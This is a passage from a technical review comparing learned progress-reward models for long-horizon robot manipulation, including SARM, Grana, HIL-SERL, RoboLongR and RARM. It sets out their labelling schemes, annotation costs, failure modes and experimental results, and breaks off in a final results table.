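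*Grana* gives the example of a model aeroplane assembled in nine subtasks, where a screw slips during the seventh. Labels for completed subtasks don't reflect the slip, and a score based on accumulated changes stays close to its earlier value. *Grana* combines both kinds of information, so it keeps the credit for the six completed subtasks and resets progress on the seventh to zero.

Subtask boundaries and local judgements therefore correct different errors. A boundary shows where the robot is in a long sequence, and a local judgement shows whether it is getting closer to the next boundary. The better argument against SARM is that its labels always rise within each subtask, not that it divides the task.

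### The cost of annotation

Mao and colleagues also measured labelling speed in a study with five annotators. One person processed 100 samples in an eight-hour shift when marking subtask boundaries and 250 when using the three labels. If one sample is one demonstration, marking subtask boundaries in SARM's 700 T-shirt demonstrations would take one person seven shifts, which is practical for a single important task but not for hundreds of tasks.

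Automatic labelling takes much less human work. Qwen3-VL marked boundaries in about 3,000 samples in eight hours on one GPU, but Mao and colleagues found the resulting progress curves stepped and badly aligned with the action. A trained ARM model labelled more than 400,000 samples in the same time. The ARM model still needs an initial set of human labels, and any systematic error in it carries over to all the data it labels.

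SARM2 moves most of the annotation to a shared preparatory stage, so labelling 100 attempts at a new task takes two to three hours. But the choice of primitives draws on an internal collection of over 10,000 annotated hours, which few groups have. That data comes from two-armed robots working at a table, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues say a mobile robot would need a new set of primitives and a retrained recogniser.

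Besides the hours of work, scoring by subtask requires someone to decide in advance what the subtasks are. Chen, Yu and colleagues discarded every demonstration that did not contain the complete sequence. This is reasonable for folding a shirt, where one step prepares the next, but less so for storing six objects, which a robot can do in any order. Finer subtasks are also not necessarily better. A model trained only on the 200 demonstrations with eight subtasks classified 20 of the 36 robot attempts correctly, while one trained on the 500 with five subtasks classified 32 correctly. The larger and more varied dataset seems to have mattered more than detailed labels.

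Human labels can also add preferences that the instruction does not mention. While cleaning the whiteboard, the robot sometimes held it by the lower bar of its stand. The board got cleaner, but it wobbled with every stroke. The annotators labelled these segments as adjustments, which earn no reward, and the policy later stopped using this grip. The preference was sensible, but it means that the reward measures a particular style of working as well as progress on the task.

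### When the model picks the wrong subtask

A model that first chooses a subtask can make a kind of error that a single progress score avoids. In SARM's version of the T-shirt task with five subtasks, the shares are 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for putting it away. Halfway through folding, the score should be

0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625.

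If the model misclassifies this as flattening, the score is at most 0.35, and if it misclassifies it as putting the shirt away, the score is at least 0.90. Either error shifts the score by at least 0.275, even if the model estimates progress within the chosen subtask perfectly.

In weighted cloning, a change of 0.01 is enough to give an action full weight. If the model briefly misclassifies folding as flattening, the actions before the sudden drop get a weight of 0 and those before the recovery get a weight of 1, regardless of what the robot was doing. In online learning, a brief error in a reward based on changes largely cancels out over the episode, though it still credits the wrong actions. A lasting error is more dangerous because the policy can keep a score of at least 0.90 if it finds a way to make an unfinished shirt look like the last subtask.

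If the detected conditions match no subtask, VICtoR treats the robot as still on the first one. One misclassified object late in a long task can therefore remove almost all the accumulated progress for as long as the error lasts.

Some subtasks also look alike. VICtoR determines the subtask from the current image alone, which cannot show whether a closed drawer holds the object. SARM takes as input the first frame and roughly the last eight seconds, which helps only if the object was put in the drawer during that time. To address this, Chen, Cao and colleagues add a memory of the execution to their reward model.

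Choosing the wrong primitive should do less damage in SARM2, because the primitive only influences how the network calculates progress and does not confine the score to a fixed range. The recogniser was correct 85% of the time overall and 98% of the time on T-shirt folding, but only 71% on setting a table and 58% on putting away an umbrella. The self-improvement experiments used folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard, where it was correct 98% and 96% of the time. It is still unknown whether a policy can improve in the same way on tasks where the recogniser is much less accurate, such as putting away an umbrella.

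## Correcting the reward with measured outcomes and execution history

Because a closed drawer hides its contents, a reward model that receives only the current image gives the same score at the start and the end of the drawer task. If the model learns from successful videos with the first image labelled 0 and the last labelled 1, predicting 0.5 for both gives the smallest squared error. The robot would then start with half the maximum score and might lose some of it by opening the drawer.

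*Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) defines a task as memory-dependent if the right action depends on a compact state z, which summarises the history and which the current observation does not reveal. For storing one object in a drawer, z could be a single yes or no, recording whether the object went in. The definition concerns actions, but the correct reward can also depend on z.

Some researchers conclude that a reward computed from images should not be used alone. They give the reward model the history of the episode and check its scores against real outcomes. If the reward model overrates a state that only the learning policy reaches, training would not reveal the error without a measured failure.

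### Success signals and human corrections

If training needs real outcomes anyway, a dense generated reward may be unnecessary. The best evidence for this comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, combines a sparse reward with human help:

1. A person operates the robot remotely for about five minutes and collects roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 images of other states. A small image classifier learns to tell them apart. Its accuracy was between 95% and 99%, depending on the task.
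2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The policy practises on the real robot. The classifier supplies the sparse reward, and tasks that involve grasping add a small penalty for using the gripper.
4. When the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state from which it can't recover, the person takes over with a 3D mouse, corrects it and hands back control.
5. The learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the practice data, which also include the corrections.

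The tasks included assembling a computer motherboard, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard. Policies trained this way succeeded in all 100 test trials of every individual task. The table compares some of these policies with imitation learning. For most tasks, the imitation policy was trained on a similar number of demonstrations and corrections, but learned to copy them instead of maximising a reward.

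| Task | Maximum episode length | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 10 s | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 12 s | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 20 s | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 20 s | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 2 s | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |
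| Assembling the whole shelf | three policies, 10–15 s each | 4.75 h in total | 1/10 | 10/10 |

The Jenga task was an exception to the procedure, because a person judged success at the end of each episode and made no corrections.

HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, finishing in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Discounting makes earlier success worth more, so reinforcement learning favours faster policies, whereas imitation copies the demonstrator's pace.

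These results are better than those of any generated reward tested on a real robot in the experiments described so far, but the episodes are short. The longest has 200 steps, at ten actions per second. The shelf is the closest to a long-horizon task, but no policy had to learn the whole task from a single reward at the end. Luo and colleagues trained three policies separately, linked them with scripted motions and allowed each policy two attempts.

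Human corrections also provide much of the guidance that a dense reward would otherwise have to provide. Luo and colleagues tested this by removing the corrections and increasing the number of demonstrations from 20 to 200. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, success was zero on all three tasks. With corrections, the sparse reward was enough because a person kept returning the robot to states from which it could succeed.

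### What human supervision costs on longer tasks

Luo and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their method can handle much longer tasks, because the amount of practice data needed grows with the horizon. The memory-card policy learned from 32,000 steps of practice, which is at least 320 attempts of up to 100 steps each. In a 3,000-step task, the same data would cover about 11 full-length attempts. Luo and colleagues suggest that a VLM could divide a long task into shorter ones, but this would bring back some of the problems of scoring by subtask.

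Later work on similar methods supports this concern. *OHP-RL* (2026), which uses human interventions as a sign of which actions people prefer, reports that learning gets harder as the horizon increases and that success rates tended to be higher when the successful state was easy to recognise in the observation. HIL-SERL's classifier has to recognise success from current images, so it would have trouble with an object hidden in a closed drawer.

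A person also has to pay attention throughout. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this a "human bottleneck", since fatigue, delayed reactions and cost limit how long and how widely such training can run. *GAINS* (2026) adds that real interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy. A person who intervenes two seconds late in a ten-second task still corrects most of the attempt. In a long task, by the time anyone notices a mistake, it may be several subtasks old and impossible to undo.

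The success signal may also need correcting. *EvoHIL* (2026) updates the success classifier while the policy trains and keeps the reward sparse. Across six tasks, its selected policies succeeded more often than the baselines. However, *EvoHIL* measures the classifier against a proxy for confirmed success, so high agreement with that proxy does not prove that the classifier recognises true success.

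HIL-SERL therefore makes a strong case against using generated rewards for short tasks whose outcome is visible, if someone can supervise for an hour or two. It did not include a comparison with a dense generated reward, so it can't show whether such a reward could replace the human corrections.

### Teaching the reward the order of events

RoboLongR, by Chen, Cao and colleagues, keeps the dense reward but makes it depend on the whole episode so far. The problem it addresses is that successful demonstrations never show a robot closing the drawer before putting the object inside. A model trained only on them has no reason to give that sequence a low score. RoboLongR's reward model therefore also learns from altered videos:

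1. The system cuts each simulated demonstration into segments. In half of the cases it also makes a copy in which two neighbouring segments have changed places, so that opening, placing and closing become opening, closing and placing.
2. The original video gets rising progress labels, at first (t/T)², where t is the current frame and T the length of the video. The shuffled copy keeps these labels up to the first frame that is out of place. Every later frame gets the label 0.
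3. The system adds rewound videos, as ReWiND does, and spliced videos. In a spliced video, one subtask comes from another successful demonstration of the same task. The order stays correct, so the labels stay the same.
4. After a first round of training, the system moves the segment boundaries to points where the predicted progress curve bends sharply. It also replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and trains for a second round.

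If opening, placing and closing each take a third of the video, the labels in the correctly ordered video are 0.11, 0.44 and 1 at the end of the three subtasks. In the shuffled copy, the label reaches 0.11 when the drawer is open, then drops to 0 and stays there.

A shuffled video also contains impossible jumps. For example, the drawer closes, and in the next frame it is open again with the object on its way in. A network could learn to detect these jumps instead of the missing prerequisite. The spliced videos are meant to prevent this, because they also contain jumps but keep their positive labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the jumps in the two kinds of video are not exactly alike, so they may still partly indicate the label.

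The model needs a memory to use the order of events. It uses a Transformer, a network that can relate any two frames within a window, here 100 frames long. A recurrent module passes a summary from one window to the next, so the model can retain information about the open drawer after those frames have left the window. Image features come from DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and a separate text model encodes the instruction. RoboLongR is therefore not built on a pretrained VLM, so its results are evidence more about history and correction than about the general knowledge of large VLMs.

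### Correcting repeated high-scoring failures

Shuffled demonstrations cannot cover every mistake a policy will make. During online learning, RoboLongR therefore compares the reward with the true result of each episode, a binary signal of success or failure.

The system flags an episode if the task failed but the progress score exceeded 0.65 at some point. Under the first-round labels, a demonstration reaches 0.65 after about 81% of its length, so a flagged attempt at some point looked almost complete. Any unflagged episode resets the count. After three consecutive flagged episodes on the same task, the system changes the reward model with one gradient step that reduces

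(1/3) Σ (average of R² over all steps of the episode),

where the sum covers the three failed episodes and R is the progress score. This pushes the score towards zero throughout all three. The policy then collects new data with the corrected reward.

Requiring three failures in a row avoids changing the model because of one unlucky attempt, but it also makes the system slow to react to occasional exploitation. If a fraction q of episodes are high-scoring failures and they occur independently, the expected number of episodes before the first correction is

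(1 − q³) / [(1 − q)q³].

This is about 4 episodes for q = 0.9, 14 for q = 0.5 and 155 for q = 0.2. Training on the real robot was limited to 120 episodes. A policy that exploits the reward almost every time would soon trigger a correction, but one that exploits it in a fifth of its attempts might not trigger any before training ends.

A failed outcome also doesn't show where the mistake was. If the robot opens the drawer, puts the object in and then fails to close the drawer, the correction lowers the scores of all three subtasks. Chen and colleagues warn that this can suppress valid partial progress and cause the reward to drift. The risk grows with the number of subtasks the robot completes before it fails.

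### Results on 18 held-out tasks

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on 20 demonstrations of each of 88 tasks in RLBench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and on 4,000 recordings of real robots. They then tested policy learning on 18 other RLBench tasks. Each policy started with behaviour cloning on 20 demonstrations of its task and then practised online. The success rates come from 150 trials per task:

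| Method | All 18 tasks | Nine tasks with strict prerequisites | Nine tasks with flexible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Sparse reward | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

ReWiND's reward model learned from the same source data, but RoboLongR did better on every task. In the drawer task, success was 14% after cloning, 34% with ReWiND and 49% with RoboLongR. For building a pyramid of blocks, the figures were 0%, 10% and 23%. RoboLongR's 32% average is still too low for practical use, but these tasks are much harder than most in earlier policy experiments.

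The test tasks are new, but they share many parts with the training tasks. The 88 training tasks include opening a drawer, closing a drawer and taking an item out of one, while one test task requires the robot to put an item in. Another test task requires putting all the groceries into a cupboard, after training that included putting in single items. Training and test tasks also use the same simulator. The result therefore shows transfer to new tasks, including new combinations of familiar movements, but is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar objects or scenes.

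In a separate test, the researchers swapped segments in copies of 180 correct demonstrations to see whether the reward responds to order. They then compared each copy's average score with the original's. RoboLongR gave the original a higher score in 90% of pairs, and ReWiND in 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The average difference in score was 0.40 for RoboLongR and 0.04 for ReWiND. Splicing videos in the correct order lowered RoboLongR's score by only 0.05, so the cuts alone do not explain its 0.40 difference.

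This is good evidence that RoboLongR learned to detect swapped segments, but weaker evidence that it learned which steps must come before others. Some test swaps were of the same kind as those in its training data, while ReWiND was not trained on swaps. Half of the demonstrations also came from tasks with flexible order, where a swap may sometimes produce another valid sequence. The test would still count a low score for that sequence as correct.

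The ablations suggest that shuffling matters most. Average success fell from 31.8% to 24.3% without shuffling, compared with 28.4% without online correction, 28.9% without recurrent memory and 28.8% with only one round of reward training. Part of RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND may come from online correction, since ReWiND's reward stayed fixed during practice. But RoboLongR was still almost six percentage points ahead without it.

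Removing the memory reduces performance by only 2.9 percentage points, although the method is designed to handle hidden history. This is likely in part because the Transformer still sees the last 100 frames, which often include the relevant event in episodes of at most 500 steps. The value of memory probably also varies between tasks. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), a benchmark that tests memory in robot policies, found the clearest gains when a decision depended on something no longer visible. Explicit memory helped little on single tasks whose progress could partly be inferred from the current state. Chen and colleagues' ablation averages over both kinds of task. A longer task would give the relevant event more time to leave the 100-frame window.

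Another component, the stage schedule, is hard to assess. The policy receives a stage number as an extra input. This number starts at the last stage and moves back by one after the policy succeeds in at least 17 of 20 episodes. Removing the schedule lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points. But none of the nine strict-prerequisite policies succeeded in more than 56% of final tests, so many training runs may never have reached the threshold. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the schedule from that of the different starting input in their comparison.

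### Forty trials on a real robot

The real-robot experiment covered storing an object in a drawer, wiping a board, stacking cups and moving them into a basket, and building an arch from blocks. Both methods used ten demonstrations of each task to adapt the reward model as well as the policy, so these tasks, unlike the simulated ones, were not held out. An annotator judged the videos without knowing which method was in use.

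RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials (95% interval 42–72%) and ReWiND in 10 of 40 (14–40%). The intervals are wide but do not overlap, so RoboLongR probably has an overall advantage on these four tasks. With only ten trials per task, the experiment does not establish an advantage on any single one. In the drawer task, for example, RoboLongR's 7 successes give an interval of 40–89%, while ReWiND's 2 give 6–51%.

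Chen and colleagues also scored some recorded failures in which the robot skipped a prerequisite. ReWiND gave substantial rewards to both valid and failed attempts, while RoboLongR separated them more clearly. In the failed board-wiping attempt, RoboLongR's score still rose a little near the end, when the task began to look finished. These are selected examples, and we can't tell from them whether the difference comes from shuffling, memory or another part of the method.

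### Strict prerequisites and flexible order

RoboLongR led ReWiND by 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strict prerequisites and by 4.2 on tasks with flexible order, as one would expect if its main strength is recognising skipped prerequisites. The robot can't place an object in a closed drawer or add the top block of a pyramid before the blocks below are in place, but it can usually set a table in any order.

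The groups differ in other ways, though. The strict group contains several stacking tasks, while the flexible group includes three tasks on which behaviour cloning never succeeded (setting up a chessboard, solving a puzzle and laying a table). A better reward may have little effect if the policy can't grasp or place objects reliably. The grouping is also approximate. Putting shoes in a box counts as flexible because either shoe can go first, yet the robot must open the lid before placing either. The reported ablations average over all 18 tasks, so they can't show that shuffling caused the larger gain on the strict group.

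RoboLongR's training may also make it less accurate on tasks whose steps can be done in more than one order. If every demonstration places the fork before the knife, a shuffled copy with the knife first gets a label of 0 from that point on, even though it shows a valid way to lay a table. Six independent objects can be placed in 720 orders, and 20 demonstrations can show at most 20 of them. Chen and colleagues list this penalty on valid orders as a limitation.

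The same rule can penalise recovery. If a robot closes the drawer too early, opens it again, puts the object in and closes it, the task succeeds. But in a shuffled training video, everything after an early closing has the label 0. The model could learn to give no reward for any progress after one mistake in the order, which would discourage the policy from correcting such mistakes.

A more explicit memory might distinguish these cases. In their survey, Zhang, Wu and colleagues recommend that progress models record which subgoals are complete, which are pending and which have been invalidated by later events. In a table-setting task, such a record could give credit for placing the knife and fork in either order. It could also withdraw credit for putting an object in a drawer if someone took it out again. RoboLongR's memory is a learned vector that nobody can inspect to see the status of each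 subgoal, and its training provides no information about which orders are equivalent.

### Rewarding only confident progress

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles unfamiliar states by withholding the reward when its confidence is low. It starts from one video of the task done successfully. Its model is a visual comparator with no language component, trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. The model compares five-frame clips, and it is trained to give high similarity to clips from the same part of a video and low similarity to clips from elsewhere or played backwards.

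During practice, the reward takes four steps to compute:

1. The system cuts the reference video into overlapping clips. Each clip j gets a progress value equal to its relative position in the video, between 0 and 1.
2. It compares the robot's latest clip with all of them and selects the most similar one. The robot can therefore be faster or slower than the demonstration.
3. It accepts the match only if the similarity is at least m(j) − 0.5, where m(j) is the highest similarity that clip j achieves within the reference video itself.
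4. If the match is accepted and its progress value is higher than any earlier one in the episode, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The threshold varies because some clips resemble many others while some match almost nothing well. A threshold that is too lenient rewards the robot for unreliable matches, while one that is too strict rarely gives it any reward, which makes the reward almost sparse again.

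Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. When the same rule of rewarding only new progress was applied to each method, the failed attempt received 50% as much reward as the successful one with RARM, compared with 88% using Robometer's estimates and 97% using GVL's. Without the confidence check, RARM gave the failed attempt almost twice as much reward as the successful one. A single pair of videos can't establish how often the check makes such a large difference.

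They then used the rewards to improve π₀ on a real two-armed robot. The learning algorithm left π₀ unchanged and only learned to choose the random input from which π₀ generates its movements. These are the successes in 30 trials after 90 practice episodes:

| Task | Time limit | Before practice | Sparse reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 8.75 s | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
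| Taking an eraser out of a box | 10 s | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing a container between the arms | 15 s | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt in three stages | 50 s | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The shirt task is the longest and shows the largest gain. The sparse reward was probably weak there because complete folds were too rare to learn from. Discounting does not explain the weakness, since the learner makes only 40 decisions per episode and a reward 40 decisions away keeps 67% of its value at γ = 0.99. RARM could reward the first fold even without a complete one, but it also needed some practice data. After 30 episodes it had only 4 successes, the same as Robometer.

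Robometer did worse than the sparse reward when passing the container, so a dense reward does not always help. RARM had one advantage in this comparison, which was a video of the exact task on the same robot. That video came from one of π₀'s own successful attempts, so the starting policy has to succeed at least once or someone has to provide a demonstration. In a simulated task, Yang and colleagues also got good results with a reference video that a video generator made from only the instruction and an image of the starting scene.

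In simulation, RARM had the best overall results across nine tasks. Every method's reward also included the simulator's success signal, and training on the longer tasks often began partway through a demonstration. Both considerably helped the generated reward guide exploration.

Yang and colleagues tested recovery by pushing the simulated arm out of position during an episode. A 20-centimetre push reduced the success rate from 95.6% to 48.2% for the policy trained with RARM, and from 48.8% to 23.7% for the one trained with Robometer. The RARM policy still succeeded more often, but both rates fell by about half, so the test gives little evidence that RARM is especially useful for learning recovery.

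Its reward rule also does not penalise setbacks, so a robot that drops an object keeps the reward it has already earned. The best-distance reward that Bushuyeu and colleagues rejected for carrying a light bulb has the same problem. If the system wrongly matches an early movement to one 90% of the way through the video, the robot can earn no further reward until it passes that point, even if it does everything in between correctly.

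Such mistakes are more likely in tasks with repeated steps, such as storing six objects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding memory or several reference videos. The confidence check doesn't solve it because it measures only how similar the movements look, so it would accept closing an empty drawer as a match for closing a full one if the movements looked alike.

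## Whether rewards learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones

Short tasks are easier to record and label than long ones, so a reward model that learned from short tasks and could then score long ones would save a lot of work. Researchers can test such a model on long tasks by comparing its progress scores with labels derived from human annotations, or by training a policy with the scores and counting how often it succeeds.

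The two tests, progress error and policy performance, can rank reward models differently. Suppose one model's score is always 0.1 too high. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) is 0.1, but every change in the score is correct, so a policy that learns from changes is unaffected. Another model is exact throughout a five-minute attempt except for one second, when its score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9. Its RMSE is only 0.035, yet weighted cloning would give full weight to whatever the robot did just before the jump. Most of the evidence on task length consists of progress errors, mostly from *Grana*, which also reports some small policy trials.

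### Scoring the unfinished subtask

The reward model in that paper, also called Grana, adds trained layers to a version of the open model Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. A user gives it the instruction and an ordered list of subtasks. For each score, it takes camera images from eight moments and makes two calls. The first selects the unfinished subtask from the list, and the second estimates how complete that subtask is. If k subtasks come before the selected one, p is the progress within it and K is the length of the list, the score is

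P = (k + p) / K.

The model aeroplane task has nine subtasks. A robot that has finished six and is halfway through the seventh, inserting a screw, scores 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it then drops the screw, the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. Every subtask counts equally, however long it takes, whereas SARM, by Chen and colleagues, weights subtasks by their average duration.

The formula assumes that finished subtasks stay finished. If the wing comes loose while the robot is inserting the screw, the score drops only if the model selects the wing subtask again. The formula then also removes the credit for every later subtask, including those whose parts are still in place.

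Because the subtasks are plain text, the same network can score a list of three or a list of eighteen. Its score can also stay close to the true one after some wrong selections. While adapting to a new task, Grana trains on the subtasks it selects itself, with a target of p = 1 if the selected subtask is already finished and p = 0 if it has not begun. Suppose the true score is 6.5/9. A model that wrongly selects the eighth subtask but correctly predicts p = 0 gives 7/9, and one that wrongly selects the sixth but correctly predicts p = 1 gives 6/9. Both scores are off by about 0.06. In SARM's T-shirt task, by comparison, confusing folding with a neighbouring subtask shifted the score by at least 0.275.

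### Labels that fall after a setback

Grana's labels address the main weakness of SARM's, which keep rising while a robot repeatedly fails to grasp an object. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and whether it succeeded. Within a subtask, they mark stretches in which the robot works badly without losing anything ("suboptimal") and stretches in which a physical failure has undone its progress ("regressed"). The rest counts as nominal. A fixed procedure then calculates the local progress label:

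1. The label starts at 0 and returns to 0 for the whole of any regressed stretch.
2. Between these resets it rises, 20 times faster in nominal stretches than in suboptimal ones.
3. In the last attempt at a subtask, it reaches 1 if the subtask succeeds and stays at 0 if it fails.
4. In an attempt that a failure interrupts, it rises to a cap below 1, or less far if the attempt was short.

In the slow drawer demonstration, the operator fails to grasp the object for 20 seconds and then places it in 12. If annotators mark the failed grasps as suboptimal, those 20 seconds count for 20 × 1 = 20 and the other 12 count for 12 × 20 = 240. The failed grasps therefore make up 20/260, or 8%, of the placing subtask, and the label for the whole task rises from 0.33 to 0.36 during them. SARM's label rose from 0.19 to 0.63 over the same 20 seconds.

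In one recording of the aeroplane task, the robot worked on the screw for 8.3 seconds, and the local label rose to 0.88. The robot then lost the screw, picked up the drill and brought it to the empty hole. The local label stayed at 0 for these 19 seconds, although the robot was doing what looks like the next step. The robot then picked up the screw again and inserted it in about 10 seconds. The label for the whole task therefore rose from 0.67 to 0.76, fell back to 0.67, and rose to 0.78.

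Setting the cap takes some measurement. For the screw, the researchers chose 0.95 after more than 20 trials, including failures they caused on purpose. Annotation is fairly quick. In a study with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, these marks took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for assigning progress scores directly. Reviewers accepted 90% of the marks without revision, compared with 76% of the scores.

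The new labels also improved another model, Robometer. The researchers trained it once with its original labels and once with the new ones, and checked whether it scored well-executed moments higher than badly executed moments of the same subtask. With the new labels, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 64% to 84% on the aeroplane and from 76% to 87% on a toy car. Random scores would rank half the pairs correctly. The percentages are rough because each task had only 12 badly executed moments.

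### Errors as a share of the task and of a subtask

On 50 tasks absent from its training data, and with no reward labels from them, Grana predicted progress with an RMSE of 0.180, compared with 0.227 for Robometer, the best alternative. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.289 if true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so both models are informative but far from exact. Training Grana on 200 tasks instead of 15, with the same compute, lowered its error by 35%. This is good evidence that varied training helps with new tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of task length.

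For that, the researchers used five long assembly tasks. They adapted Grana, SARM, SARM2 and Robometer to each task with 15 labelled attempts and tested them on 24 to 30 others. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which received the subtask list but no training on the task. *Grana* reports the errors in subtasks, and dividing by the number of subtasks converts them to fractions of the task:

| Task | Subtasks (up to) | Grana, in subtasks | Grana, fraction of task | Best other adapted model, fraction of task | GPT-6, fraction of task |
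|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.097 |
| Fire engine | 9 | 0.226 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| Aeroplane | 9 | 0.308 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.394 | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.256 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.101 |

Grana's error, as a fraction of the task, is smallest on the longest task. This doesn't mean long tasks are easier to score, because each subtask is also a smaller fraction of the whole. A model that always selected the right subtask but didn't measure progress within it, and always estimated it as half done, would be off by about 0.289 subtasks. That is 0.096 of a three-part task but only 0.016 of an eighteen-part one.

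Grana's error, measured in subtasks, is lowest on the circuit, highest on the red car and in between on the eighteen-part task. Five tasks with different objects and movements are not enough to establish a trend, but there is no sign that accuracy after adaptation falls sharply as the number of subtasks increases.

On the aeroplane and the red car, Grana's error is slightly higher than 0.289, the error of the model that always outputs "half done". This could be because Grana occasionally selects the wrong subtask or because it estimates progress poorly within the right one. An average error doesn't distinguish between these causes, although they would affect a policy differently.

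### What the short tasks contributed

The results above come from models that had seen 15 labelled attempts at the same long task. To find out how much the earlier training on other tasks contributed, the researchers repeated the adaptation from the original Qwen3.5, with the same architecture, data and procedure:

| Task and labelled attempts | Error without pretraining, in subtasks | Error with pretraining, in subtasks | Reduction |
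|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, 15 | 0.382 | 0.308 | 19.4% |
| Aeroplane, 100 | 0.311 | 0.262 | 15.8% |
| Red car, 15 | 0.502 | 0.394 | 21.5% |
| Red car, 100 | 0.445 | 0.319 | 28.3% |

The most direct evidence that knowledge from short tasks carries over to longer ones comes from comparing models with and without pretraining. With 15 labelled attempts, the pretrained model was about as accurate on the aeroplane task as the model without pretraining was with 100, and it was more accurate on the red car task. Pretraining saved roughly 85 labelled attempts per task. At four minutes per attempt and 1.5 minutes of annotation per minute of video, that is about eight and a half hours of annotation per task.

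The 200 pretraining tasks were mostly short, but some of the gain may come from the longer ones. Transfer also seems to depend on the model. The researchers pretrained SARM2 as well, mapping the new subtasks onto its fixed vocabulary by hand. Pretraining lowered SARM2's error by 10% and 18% with 15 labelled attempts, but raised it by 4% and 2% with 100.

Dividing the task into subtasks helped independently of pretraining. On the aeroplane task, with 15 labelled attempts, a version that estimated progress for the whole task directly had an error of 0.462 subtasks, while the version that selected a subtask first had an error of 0.382. With 100 attempts, the errors were 0.359 and 0.311.

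### The red car without adaptation

The researchers also scored the red car with models that had no training on it. They let one model select the subtask and, in some cases, had another estimate the progress within it:

| Selects the subtask | Estimates progress within it | Correct selections | Error, in subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | GPT-6, for the whole task | – | 1.578 |
| GPT-6 | GPT-6 | 87% | 0.524 |
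| GPT-6 | Robometer | 87% | 0.624 |
| GPT-6 | Grana | 87% | 0.494 |
| Grana | Grana | 69% | 1.380 |
| Original Qwen3.5 | Original Qwen3.5 | 25% | 3.068 |

When GPT-6 estimated progress on the whole task directly, its error was 1.578 subtasks, or 0.158 of the task. When it selected a subtask first, the error fell to 0.524 subtasks, or 0.052 of the task. Some of the difference may come from the scoring convention, which counts every subtask as an equal share of the task, because a model that judges the whole task has no obvious reason to divide it that way.

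When Grana selected the subtask itself, it was wrong almost a third of the time, and its error of 1.38 subtasks was not much better than that of GPT-6 without subtasks. When GPT-6 selected the subtask and Grana estimated progress within it, the error fell to 0.494, slightly lower than when GPT-6 did both. So Grana's learned estimates of progress within a subtask were useful on an unfamiliar long task, but it was much worse at identifying which subtask the robot was on. After adaptation with 15 labelled attempts, Grana selected the correct subtask 95% of the time.

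Grana's unadapted error on the red car is more than a whole subtask. As a fraction of the task, that error is 0.138, which is lower than its 0.180 on the 50 held-out tasks, but this difference alone doesn't show that Grana scores long tasks better than other unfamiliar ones.

GPT-6's results suggest that a strong general model can score tasks of about ten subtasks well if someone gives it a list of the subtasks. GPT-6 was more accurate than SARM, SARM2 and Robometer on the fire engine, aeroplane and red car, even though those models had adapted to each task. But on the eighteen-part Pupgo car, it was off by 1.8 subtasks, while the worst adapted model was off by 0.4. The longer list may be the cause, but this is uncertain because the Pupgo car is a single task and its parts were also unfamiliar.

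GPT-6 is also slow and expensive. Each score required two calls covering 64 images in total and took 41.55 seconds, 29 of them to select the subtask. Scoring a 340-second attempt at one frame per second would cost about $38 and take almost four hours if the calls ran one after another. Grana took 0.16 seconds per score on an Nvidia H100 processor. GPT-6 is practical for labelling a modest set of recordings, possibly with calls in parallel, but far too slow to score a policy during practice.

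### Policies trained with Grana's scores

Grana can use images from after the moment it is scoring, so the policy-learning experiments score recorded attempts. Two of these experiments used tasks for which Grana had no labels. For each task, a cloned policy made 45 or 50 attempts, the reward model scored them, and offline reinforcement learning improved the policy. Grana's rewards led to 13 successes in 20 trials at inserting a star and 8 in 12 at moving tubes from a box to a rack. The best alternatives achieved 10 in 20 and 5 in 12. Each gap of three successes could easily be chance. The tasks also have only one and three subtasks.

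The long-task trials used the aeroplane and the red car, which take three to five minutes, and the reward models had adapted with 100 labelled attempts at each. The researchers first trained a policy on 20 demonstrations, which succeeded 25% of the time. In the first round, they added 12 recordings of the policy at work with human corrections, and compared equal weights with weights based on changes in progress. In the second, they started from the best policy so far and added 12 of its own successful attempts instead. Each result comes from 12 trials:

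| Round and task | Equal weights | SARM2 | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, aeroplane | 5/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
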